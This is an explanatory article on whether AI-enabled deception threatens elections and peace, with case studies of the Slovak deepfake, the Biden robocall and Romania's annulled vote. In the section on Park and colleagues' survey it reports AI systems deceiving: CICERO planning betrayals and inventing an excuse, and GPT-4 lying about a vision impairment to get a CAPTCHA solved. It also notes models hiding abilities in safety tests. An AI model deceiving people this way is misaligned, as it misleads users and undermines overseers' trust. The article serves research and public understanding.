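# AI deception at scale as a threat to elections and global security

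## The argument that deceptive AI threatens elections and peace

Artificial intelligence systems can write, speak and generate video well enough to pass for human sources. Since at least 2018, AI risk researchers have warned that people will use this ability to deceive others on a large scale, which could damage elections and relations between states. Voters might back a candidate, stay at home or reject a valid result because of something that never happened, and governments, or the publics that pressure them, might move towards war for similar reasons. Critics, many of them scholars of political communication, reply that lies were easy to produce long before AI and that changing many people's minds is very hard. Both camps accept that AI can make convincing fakes, but they disagree about the effects those fakes have.

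### What counts as deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematically" rules out accidents. A chatbot that gets a date wrong or hallucinates a court case, meaning that it confidently fabricates one, is deceptive only if its falsehoods form a pattern that serves some other end, such as winning a game or pleasing the user.

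Park and colleagues' definition covers any behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human, whether or not the AI system has beliefs or intentions. They think some systems may have beliefs and goals, on the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Someone who thinks a language model only plays roles can still observe it playing a deceptive one. The definition is broad enough to include flattery by chatbots and the repetition of popular misconceptions as well as planned lies, and Park and colleagues grant that some readers will object. Whether AI systems have intentions matters less for elections and war, because a human with intentions is usually involved.

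Persuasion is broader and more innocent than deception. It means changing someone's attitude or behaviour through communication, whether the claims are true or false. The two overlap because a campaign can persuade people with accurate figures but also mislead them by carefully selecting which figures to present. Companies and regulators also use the term "harmful manipulation" for changing beliefs or behaviour in ways that bypass or exploit a person's reasoning and cause harm.

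It also matters who is deceiving. Often a person or state uses AI as a tool, as when a campaigner orders a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person or event falsely) or a state runs an influence operation (an organised effort to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it). A company could also steer its own model to give users beliefs that suit the company, or a model could deceive people while pursuing a goal that nobody intended it to have. The argument about elections and war mostly concerns people and companies. Park and colleagues care most about deception by the model itself, and they set deepfakes aside because a deepfake alone does not involve an AI manipulating anyone. In most election cases, then, the deceiver in their sense is the person using the AI to make the forgery.

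### Six links

For deceptive AI to swing an election or start a conflict, six things have to hold together:

1. Capability: an AI system can produce convincing falsehoods.
2. Access: a hostile actor can use such a system.
3. Reach: the message gets to the people it is meant for.
4. Belief: those people change their minds because of it.
5. Action: votes or official decisions change as a result.
6. Lasting harm: the outcome is serious and hard to reverse.

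The chance that a single attempt does lasting harm is the chance of capability, times the chance of access given capability, and so on down the list. For illustration, a 50% chance at each of the six links gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, while 80% at each gives about 26%. If the chance at any link is zero, the total is zero. For example, a flawless forged recording changes no votes if nobody plays it. Even a forgery that everyone believes doesn't affect the result if the candidate it targets was losing anyway.

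Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1.6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, fifty attempts have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. But if attempts fail for a shared reason, such as voters ignoring sources they don't know, the chance is lower because later attempts will fail for the same reason.

An attempt to disrupt the 2017 French presidential election failed even though the attackers had the capability and access they needed. According to the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, Russian operatives stole a large number of documents in an effort to stop Emmanuel Macron, doctored some of them and released them all publicly. The operation failed because it was easy to trace, Macron's staff had planted false documents in their own systems to confuse thieves, the doctored material wasn't very damning, and the release left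 the campaign and the press enough time to point this out. Chesney and Citron call it a dodged bullet and note that the attackers could have waited until the polls opened.

Deceptive AI can also do damage by making genuine recordings easier to deny. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. This requires no actual forgery, only a public that knows good forgeries exist and an audience that would like to believe the denial. The liar's dividend therefore grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds. Similarly, the losers of an election can cite the mere possibility of fakery as grounds for rejecting the result.

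### From forged videos to deceptive models

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gave an early and full account of the threat. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes and the AI company OpenAI, among others. The report built on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covered only technology that existed or looked plausible within five years. Its political scenarios included realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, personalised messages to voters in swing districts, and floods of noise that make true information hard to find. It also considered the companies that run media platforms, which can promote or bury content to sway opinion. It noted that Facebook had already altered the feeds of over half a million users to change the emotional tone of their posts, with modest effect.

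Brundage and colleagues reasoned that deception at scale used to need many skilled people, and that software that does their work lets more actors attempt it, faster and against more targets. They were much less sure about the effect on people's beliefs. They thought bots helped spread false news but found it unclear how far bots shaped public opinion, and they judged that authentication still had an edge over forgery in 2018. They also argued that even bots that only lowered trust online would help movements that thrive on distrust, and that authoritarian governments were especially well placed to gain.

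Chesney and Citron added an account of timing to the argument. Even a short-lived falsehood could do lasting harm if it spreads during what they called "decisional chokepoints", narrow windows in which people make irrevocable decisions and a correction may come too late. The eve of an election is one such window. A summit is another, since a fake that enrages the public at home could make it impossible for a leader to sign an agreement.

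They observed that making deepfakes requires knowledge, which spreads, rather than a scarce material like plutonium. They also cited an analysis of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that users were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than accurate news and that humans, not bots, were responsible for the difference. They concluded from this that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

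The real episodes in their article only moderately support this strong prediction. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, faked a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Both hoaxes did limited harm because they came without evidence and anyone could check the facts. Chesney and Citron argued that deepfakes would supply the missing evidence, such as a recorded call in which a health official seems to order a cover-up. They might, but people in Atlanta could still have checked whether there was an outbreak.

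Their example of the quarrel between Saudi Arabia and Qatar was closer to a real diplomatic case. A hack may have inflamed that quarrel by placing invented quotations from Qatar's emir, in plain text, on a Qatari news site.

### CICERO and the deceiving machine

Park and colleagues shifted attention from people who use AI to make forgeries to the models themselves. Their best-known example is CICERO, a system Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets. Players need alliances, but nothing enforces them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Meta's paper in *Science*, describes a language model joined to a planning system that infers what other players believe and intend, then generates messages to further its own plans. Across 40 games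 in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

Meta had tried to make CICERO honest. Its researchers trained it on a "truthful" subset of the game data and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. They described the result as "largely honest and helpful".

Park and colleagues then read the game transcripts. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The plan to attack came before the promise, so the broken promise can't be explained as a later change of plans. CICERO finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another exchange, a player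 asked CICERO where it had been during a ten-minute outage, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

*Human-level full-press Diplomacy*, a collection of facts about the system, reports that CICERO was apparently more honest than most human players, and that Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, thought it had become more honest over time, as strong human players do. Park and colleagues present selected messages and give no rate of deception, so both accounts can be true. *Diplomacy* also rewards betrayal, and its players expect some. The transcripts do show, more narrowly, that a developer's deliberate effort to train for honesty did not remove planned deception from a system whose objective was to win. This matters to the political argument about access as well as capability, because it weakens the hope that a company's training will reliably keep deceptive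 behaviour out of a product that others can use.

Other examples in the survey support the same conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A human evaluator had given it hints when it got stuck but did not suggest that it lie.

Park and colleagues discuss elections only briefly. They describe how AI could write false news and divisive posts, make videos tailored to individual voters, or impersonate election officials and send out wrong voting instructions. Impersonation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can keep people from voting without changing their political views, for example by giving them the wrong date. These are all possibilities, however, and the paper's evidence comes from games and laboratory tests, none of which measure an effect on an electorate.

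The United Nations has raised both concerns. In September 2025 António Guterres, then Secretary-General, warned that fabricated audio and video "can trigger diplomatic crises", as UN News (2025) reported, and insisted that humans keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception*, a brief for the Secretary-General dated 19 March 2026, listed "large scale social and political disruptions" and loss of control over AI systems among the possible results of deceptive AI. It found that tools for detecting and controlling such behaviour were not keeping pace, and called for shared evaluation standards and closer international cooperation.

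The brief supports the election argument less than it first appears to. It defines AI deception as an AI system misleading people or other systems about what it knows, intends or can do. That includes a model that hides its abilities during a safety test, but not a faked recording of a candidate, which misleads people about the candidate. The brief focuses on the risk that deceptive models could escape human oversight, and it presents misinformation and polarisation as further consequences. Showing that AI threatens next year's election would take a different kind of evidence.

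### The sceptics' case

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) is the most direct reply to this argument. It challenges the common claims that generative AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized.

They argue that a larger supply of misinformation increases consumption only if people want falsehoods they can't already get. False stories are already free and abundant, and most go unread. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. Members of that group have no special access to it, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they seek it out. Attention is also limited, so another million false articles would mostly compete with the millions that people already ignore. This objection concerns reach, the share of intended targets who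 encounter a message.

On this view, improving the quality of fakes has a limited effect because crude ones already work. Photoshop has been around for decades, and fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. Since most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raises the appeal of reliable news before the balance shifted toward misinformation. The estimate is useful for thinking about overall news consumption, but it is less relevant to a single forgery in the last days of a campaign, which could matter without changing that balance.

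On personal targeting, they answer that the main expense is getting a message in front of someone, which cheaper writing doesn't reduce. They are also not very worried about the liar's dividend. They acknowledge limited evidence that dismissing real evidence as fake can work for politicians, but note that Donald Trump questioned the "Access Hollywood" tape without generative AI. They expect partisanship and trust in the speaker to decide who accepts such a denial. They seem right about that, but their argument is less reassuring about how often people will make such denials.

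Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the question after the elections of 2024 and argued that the predicted AI upheaval had not happened, with politicians' own willingness to lie mattering far more. They put most weight on the difficulty of mass persuasion, and the numbers they gather are sobering for anyone in advertising:

- A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in US general elections at zero. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero.
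- In another study, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. It produced small differences in turnout.
- When researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, they detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates.

Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false. When they erred, they tended to disbelieve true stories. This is evidence against the view that the public is gullible, but people already inclined to reject accurate news may also be more receptive to liars who dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

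The sceptics largely accept that AI can produce convincing fakes and that the tools are widely available, but they doubt that the fakes reach many voters, are believed or change what people do. Even small effects can matter in a close race. Suppose a fake reaches 10% of voters and one in fifty of those switches from one candidate to the other. Then 0.2% of the electorate has switched, and the gap between the candidates moves by 0.4 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one and adds it to the other. Few national elections are that close, though some are. Halving the reach would halve the effect, which is why the sceptics' point about attention is their best one. Their evidence on persuasion is less decisive here, because those field experiments measured ordinary campaigning and not a forged confession on the eve of a vote.

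Conversation may be a bigger gap in the skeptics' argument. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation as entirely speculative. Two years later Simon and Altay included relationships between people and AI among the six main arguments they had to answer. They accepted growing evidence that talking with a language model can change opinions on subjects from conspiracy theories to climate, but replied that researchers had paid the participants to have those conversations and that getting voters into them is expensive. In experiments since then, AI has out-argued skilled human persuaders, which weakens the argument that AI won't change voters' beliefs. The argument that it will struggle to reach voters remains stronger, although forecasts of AI swarms, coordinated groups of AI-controlled personas, describe one way it could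 reach them.

The sceptics also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and in 2023 they could not rule out larger harms elsewhere. Their evidence is also about mass publics, so how far it applies to war depends on whom a deception would have to persuade. Chesney and Citron expected capable intelligence agencies to assess a suspicious recording sensibly, so they saw the greater danger in an angry public that leaves its government little room to back down. If conflict starts this way, the difficulty of mass persuasion offers protection in international crises as well as in elections. But in a nuclear crisis the target might be a few officials with minutes to decide, and experiments on political advertising have almost no bearing on them.

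## Faked voices before votes in Slovakia and New Hampshire

People who warn about AI and elections usually cite two fakes, each released two days before a vote. In Slovakia, in September 2023, a forged recording seemed to catch a party leader planning to rig the election. In New Hampshire, in January 2024, a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told Democrats not to vote in their party's primary. Both fakes reached thousands of people within hours, so the tools to make and spread them clearly work and are available. It is much harder to establish whether the fakes changed anyone's vote or kept anyone at home.

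### The Slovak recording

The main rivals in Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 were Robert Fico, whose party Smer wanted to end military support for Ukraine, and Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia. On 28 September a video began to circulate with still pictures of Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová, and audio in which the two seemed to discuss manipulating the election. The conversation had never happened. The sound was so poor that the video came with subtitles.

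Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the clip spread. Someone created the file that morning, apparently after 10 a.m. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his public channel on the messaging app Telegram, where it drew about 13,000 views. He had taken it from a private account called "Gabika Ha", the earliest known source. Around three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on his two Facebook accounts and got about 50,000 more views. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP put the total at over 100,000, and mentioned another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. People also shared the clip by email and WhatsApp, where nobody can count the audience.

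The clip came out during Slovakia's pre-election silence period, when the media may not discuss election-related developments. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call the rule a remnant of the era of legacy media and think the timing amplified the clip. The rule restrained newsrooms that could have rebutted the forgery, but not the personal Facebook accounts that did most of the spreading. Still, Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied the conversation, the police warned about AI fakes within an hour of Marček's post, and AFP published its rebuttal shortly before ten that night. That left all of Friday for the correction to circulate, but nobody knows how many of the people who heard the clip saw the correction.

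Nobody has identified the maker either. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to rig the election for Progressive Slovakia, a claim similar to the story on the recording. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw the resemblance but could not prove a connection. *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, published by CEDMO, a network of Central European fact-checkers and researchers, reports that the police first decided the recording was too unpersuasive to justify a criminal case. A prosecutor made them look again, but they gave up in October 2024 because they could not trace the culprit. The prosecutor then reopened the case for a third attempt.

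### Did it change the Slovak result?

Fico's party, Smer, won with about 23% of the vote in the official count, nearly 150,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia, which took about 18%. Within two months, The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that an altered video had "swung" the election. The main reason for suspicion was that Šimečka lost after leading in the polls, including the exit polls.

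The exit polls can't support that suspicion. Exit pollsters ask people how they have just voted, so any voter whom the clip had turned against Šimečka would have reported voting for someone else. When an exit poll and the count disagree, the poll is probably wrong. De Nadal and Jančárik suggest the error arose because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to cooperate with pollsters. If those supporters also avoided the earlier polls, some or all of Šimečka's lead may never have existed.

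The size of the gap also weakens the claim. Each switched vote changes the gap by two, so the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for the whole gap. That is more than half of the roughly 130,000 counted views. Some of those were probably repeat views, and many must have come from followers of Harabin and Marček who were never going to vote for Šimečka. If the clip worked by keeping his supporters at home, it would have needed to affect twice as many people. Private messages could have added considerably to its reach, but these would be very high conversion rates for any message.

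De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's victory by conditions that long predate the recording. Pro-Kremlin websites had been trying to sway Slovak opinion since at least 2010. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, the war had strained energy supplies and brought in many refugees, and a large majority regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. These conditions make it believable that Fico could have won without the forgery, but they don't show that it had no effect, and De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that they do. They are wary of the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that misinformation matters little because few people consume it. In a country with so little trust in the news, they expect more people to look for alternatives, often on apps where researchers can't follow them. They also note that well-known politicians shared the fake as if it were genuine,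 so its audience did not depend on anonymous accounts.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, takes the opposite view, arguing that the clip energised disenchanted voters and so helped Fico, though it concedes that its analysis is speculative because data is lacking. It is at least more plausible that the clip mobilised voters than that it converted them, because CEDMO's researchers found that 53% of Slovaks already believed that someone could manipulate the election, and Smer and the far-right party Republika had spent months campaigning on that fear. But Republika finished with 4.75%, just below the 5% needed to enter parliament. If the clip had brought out many people who feared fraud, Republika should have benefited, and fewer than 10,000 extra votes would have given it seats. This is only weak evidence against mobilisation, since Republika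 might have done even worse without the clip.

### The Biden robocall

The New Hampshire case is much better documented, and the culprit is known. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script in President Biden's style that included his pet word "malarkey". At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January 2024, he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician. The magician, who received $150, used ElevenLabs voice software to make two versions and sent them back at 10:13. These details come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which describes the investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator.

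The message told Democrats, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This falsely implied that anyone who voted in Tuesday's primary could not vote in November. The calls began soon after six on Sunday evening, and by 7:12 a company called Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 of them. Some accounts give a figure of up to 25,000, about the number Kramer had first asked for.

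Kramer also faked the number that appeared on recipients' phones, a practice called spoofing. He wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one, and he chose that of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who, Fortune (2024) reported, was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Biden was not on the ballot because the national party had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar. The number made the calls more believable, but it also helped to expose them, because recipients rang Sullivan back. Eleven had done so by about eight that evening. She complained to the state attorney general on Monday morning. News outlets were already covering the calls, and the White House confirmed that day that the voice was fake, before voting had begun.

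An industry tracing group followed the calls back to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle them, although Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Spoofing hides the caller from the person who answers but not from the companies that carry the call. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation, which named Voice Broadcasting, a firm under the same ownership. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

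Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. He testified that he recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press). The evidence for this motive is mixed. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, although he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls. When the story broke, he sent the magician a link with the message "shhhhhhh", then kept quiet for a month. But he told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and knew she would "blow it up", which does sound like someone who wanted attention.

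### The FCC's ruling and the court cases

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, because no person is speaking. The Act generally forbids calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them beforehand. Callers who use AI-generated voices therefore need consent and must also identify themselves. AI robocalls remain lawful if the caller meets these conditions, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many headlines announced that they were now illegal. The ruling also confirmed that state attorneys general can sue over such calls.

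The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act. The violation was his use of a false phone number, and the FCC treated the cloned voice mainly as evidence that he intended to deceive. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled it because the conduct was so serious. Lingo settled for $1 million.

Kramer told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case involving AT&T and Verizon that the FCC may issue such penalties without a jury. The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) that the FCC may do so because nobody has to pay until the government has sued and won before a jury. On that reading, the FCC's order alone does not oblige Kramer to pay.

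New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. These defences depended on the unusual circumstances of that primary, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a similar call before a general election.

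But Kramer lost a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. He never appeared in court, so the judge took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found him liable on all four counts, including attempted voter intimidation under the Voting Rights Act, and proposed $7,500 for each of the three voters. The district judge approved this in November 2025. The League welcomed the accompanying nationwide injunction, which permanently bars Kramer from repeating the scheme. All three voters had recognised the fake and voted anyway, but they still won because the law forbids attempted intimidation even when it fails.

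### Measuring what one fake does

Neither the regulators nor the courts needed to find out how many people the calls kept from voting. To estimate that number, a researcher would have to know who heard the fake, which of them believed it, and whether similar people who didn't hear it voted. If half of the people Kramer called went on to vote, for example, the calls' effect on turnout would still be unknown without the turnout of similar people he did not call.

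Timing makes all of this harder. Two days leaves little time for a correction to reach voters, as Chesney and Citron feared, and very little for research. Nobody had a survey ready to run between the fake and the vote, and after the vote people's memories of what they heard and believed mix with their feelings about the result.

The Slovak data are nearly useless for measuring whether the recording changed votes. View counts don't identify voters, the ballot is secret, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample whether they had heard the clip and thought it real. Even a good survey after the election would have been hard to interpret, because the audience selected itself. People who follow Harabin on Telegram were already unlikely to support Šimečka, so if most listeners voted for Fico, that would reflect who follows Harabin more than the effect of the recording.

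The effect on turnout would be easier to measure in New Hampshire than in Slovakia. Voice Broadcasting had a list of the numbers to call, and American states record who voted in each election, though not for whom. Kramer wanted roughly 25,000 calls and got 9,581. If his list included people the system never dialled, they could serve as the comparison group, provided the dialling order was unrelated to how likely people were to vote. With about 9,600 people in each group and turnout near one half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points. A drop of two points, or about 190 votes, would probably be detectable. Neither the FCC nor the court reported such a comparison.

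Even that would not show who believed the voice. The three plaintiffs weren't fooled, but people who sue over their voting rights aren't typical voters. One woman who called Sullivan said she had received a call from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list, so she may well have thought it was real. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate by more than 50,000 votes, and he would still have won if every call had kept one of his supporters at home.

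Researchers could test how a faked recording changes beliefs by playing it to a random half of their participants, asking everyone what they believe, and comparing the two halves. But the experiment would not show how many voters a real forger would reach, because the researchers would decide who heard the recording.

### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

The flood of fakes that many people expected after these two cases did not come in 2024, when more than 60 countries held elections. Carr and Köhler of the Munich Security Conference (2024) reviewed the year up to September and found that deceptive AI content was both rarer and less effective than expected. Most disinformation still used ordinary methods, such as misleading edits of genuine videos. *Don't Panic (Yet)* reached much the same conclusion. In Slovakia, CEDMO found that AI disinformation did not significantly interfere in the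 2024 presidential and European elections.

There is better evidence of how common deepfakes were than of what effect they had. Carr and Köhler compared election results with what polls had suggested and saw no clear sign that AI had swung any of them. But polls often miss by several points for other reasons, as Slovakia's did, so this method can detect only large effects, not a fake that shifted the vote by half a point in a close race.

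Carr and Köhler attribute the calm to new laws and company safeguards, cautious campaign professionals, voters with settled preferences, and AI tools that were not yet good enough to replace the older tricks. The last explanation has weakened the most, because AFP's fact-checker could point to unnatural intonation in the Šimečka recording, but voice software has improved a great deal since 2023.

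Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, put more weight on social restraints. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the elections there, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The fact-checkers and other defenders had expected deceptive fakes of candidates but saw relatively few. In India, political content creators mostly used AI to promote candidates or make jokes, and they often made its use obvious because a deceptive fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. Such fears do little to restrain a foreign government or an anonymous account like "Gabika Ha". Interviews also can't establish how many deceptive fakes went unnoticed. Daepp and colleagues think AI helped propagandists more by producing many varied versions of a message, in several languages, that are harder to detect.

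There was also some sign of the liar's dividend. An Indian candidate claimed that an audio clip of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, but independent fact-checkers judged it authentic. When Biden withdrew from the presidential race that summer, false claims spread that his televised address was a deepfake.

Cases in later elections look rather different from a single forged voice. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote in December 2024 over a suspected online influence campaign. In the 2026 US midterms, political campaigns used AI-generated material in their own advertising.

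## Romania's annulled presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent almost unknown a few weeks earlier, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court cancelled the whole election, citing covert promotion on TikTok and hidden campaign money. Unlike the Slovak and New Hampshire cases, which involved a forged voice, this case concerned how a real candidate became popular.

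According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), polls had put Georgescu below 1% at the start of November and at 10.6% just before the vote. He won 22.94%, or 2.12 million votes. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European candidate, came second with 19.18%, only 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu and Lasconi were due to meet in a runoff on 8 December.

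After a losing candidate complained, the court ordered a recount of every ballot, and on 2 December it confirmed the result. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified a set of intelligence notes. International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) records that the court unanimously annulled the election on its own initiative on 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff.

*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the Constitutional Court's reasons for annulling the election. The court found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage from misused platform algorithms and from campaign material without the labels that electoral law requires. It also found that his declaration of zero campaign spending contradicted the intelligence notes, and it objected to the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

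### What the intelligence notes contain

In the notes, the Romanian Intelligence Service said that 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. TikTok told the service that it had found only 1,183 accounts that put the same Georgescu hashtag on all their videos. The company said 76 of them existed only to promote him, and it attributed most of the others to real people posting voluntarily.

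Much of the coordination took place on Telegram, where subscribers to one channel received instructions on which hashtags and emoji to use and how to alter copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and about five times as many a week later, so most joined after Georgescu had won.

The Romanian Intelligence Service noted that the accounts did not share internet addresses, and took this as a sign of deliberate method. But thousands of unconnected supporters would have separate addresses too, so this can't distinguish a covert network from an enthusiastic following. The service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports that TikTok's own analysis found no bot farms on the platform and described the people involved as "coordinated volunteers" with skilled marketers behind them. The same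 list of findings includes the allegation that an unnamed state actor coordinated the accounts.

The paid influencers are the clearest example of deception. Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024) summarises an interior ministry note on more than 100 influencers with a combined total of over 8 million active followers. They posted apparently neutral videos under hashtags such as "a suitable leader for me", usually without disclosing the payment. The rate was 400 lei (about €80) for every 20,000 followers. Comments below the videos then promoted a particular candidate, and some came from accounts that seemed to exist only for that purpose. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting.

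That method is well designed to hide an advertisement, but the ministry's figures make its effect on the vote harder to judge. The ministry found no artificial amplification on TikTok before election day, and views jumped to hundreds of millions after 25 November, when people had already voted.

The evidence of Russian involvement was mostly that the influencer campaign resembled earlier Russian and pro-Russian campaigns. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs called it identical to one that Russia had run in Ukraine before the invasion. The ministry also found that some of the posts reused text from a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova. Reused text is better evidence than a similar method, which anyone can copy, but neither shows who paid.

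The evidence on money is stronger. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman with links to cryptocurrency firms, paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users promoting Georgescu. Many reports repeat a larger figure of over €1 million, which is the intelligence service's total for Peșchir's donations on TikTok. A South African company also emailed influencers offering them €1,000 to share a video.

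The notes also describe more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks. Attackers had broken into a map server at the electoral authority, and login details for election websites had appeared on Russian cybercrime forums. The Romanian Intelligence Service thought the scale and methods pointed to a state attacker, but admitted that it had no "clear data on the attacker or on the impact on the electoral process".

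The Special Telecommunications Service (STS), which runs the systems for recording turnout and adding up results, reported no sign of compromised voting data. The STS and the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) were largely describing different systems, although SpotMedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections* presents their accounts as contradictory. Since the recount also upheld the result, the hackers almost certainly didn't change it.

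### The part AI played

There is no public evidence that the campaign used generative AI. Neither of the intelligence service's notes mentions AI, and Agerpres's summary of the other notes describes paid people, hashtags and comment accounts, but no deepfakes or machine-written posts. The second note refers to messages spreading "in swarms", but the phrase describes people following instructions from Telegram and Discord, not AI-run personas.

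The court referred to AI, but neither Dobrescu's summary nor the one in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) mentions a specific AI tool or post. The judges may have had TikTok's recommendation system in mind, since it uses machine learning to choose which video each user sees next. If so, AI helped distribute the campaign, as it does everything else on TikTok. People who cite Romania as an election undone by AI deception are therefore relying more on the wording of the ruling than on the evidence.

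### Investigations since the annulment

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published its findings in February 2025. The Romanian version, *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), covers the manipulation of TikTok's algorithm and the use of influencers. The agency works from publicly accessible content, which can reveal a pattern of posting but not how many votes the posts changed. Ernst reports in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers. This complicates the simplest account of the interference, though it doesn't rule out Russian money.

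After the first round, the European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has taken much longer than the Romanian court did. In October 2026 the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). It could fine TikTok up to 6% of its global turnover. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, but that was in a separate case, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

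Romanian prosecutors charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. They also charged Georgescu with six offences in 2025. None concerned the TikTok campaign, as VSquare points out, so even a conviction would not show that manipulation had won him votes. He went on trial on 9 September 2026 with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) describes the central accusation, that the two men discussed using people with military training to turn protests violent after the annulment.

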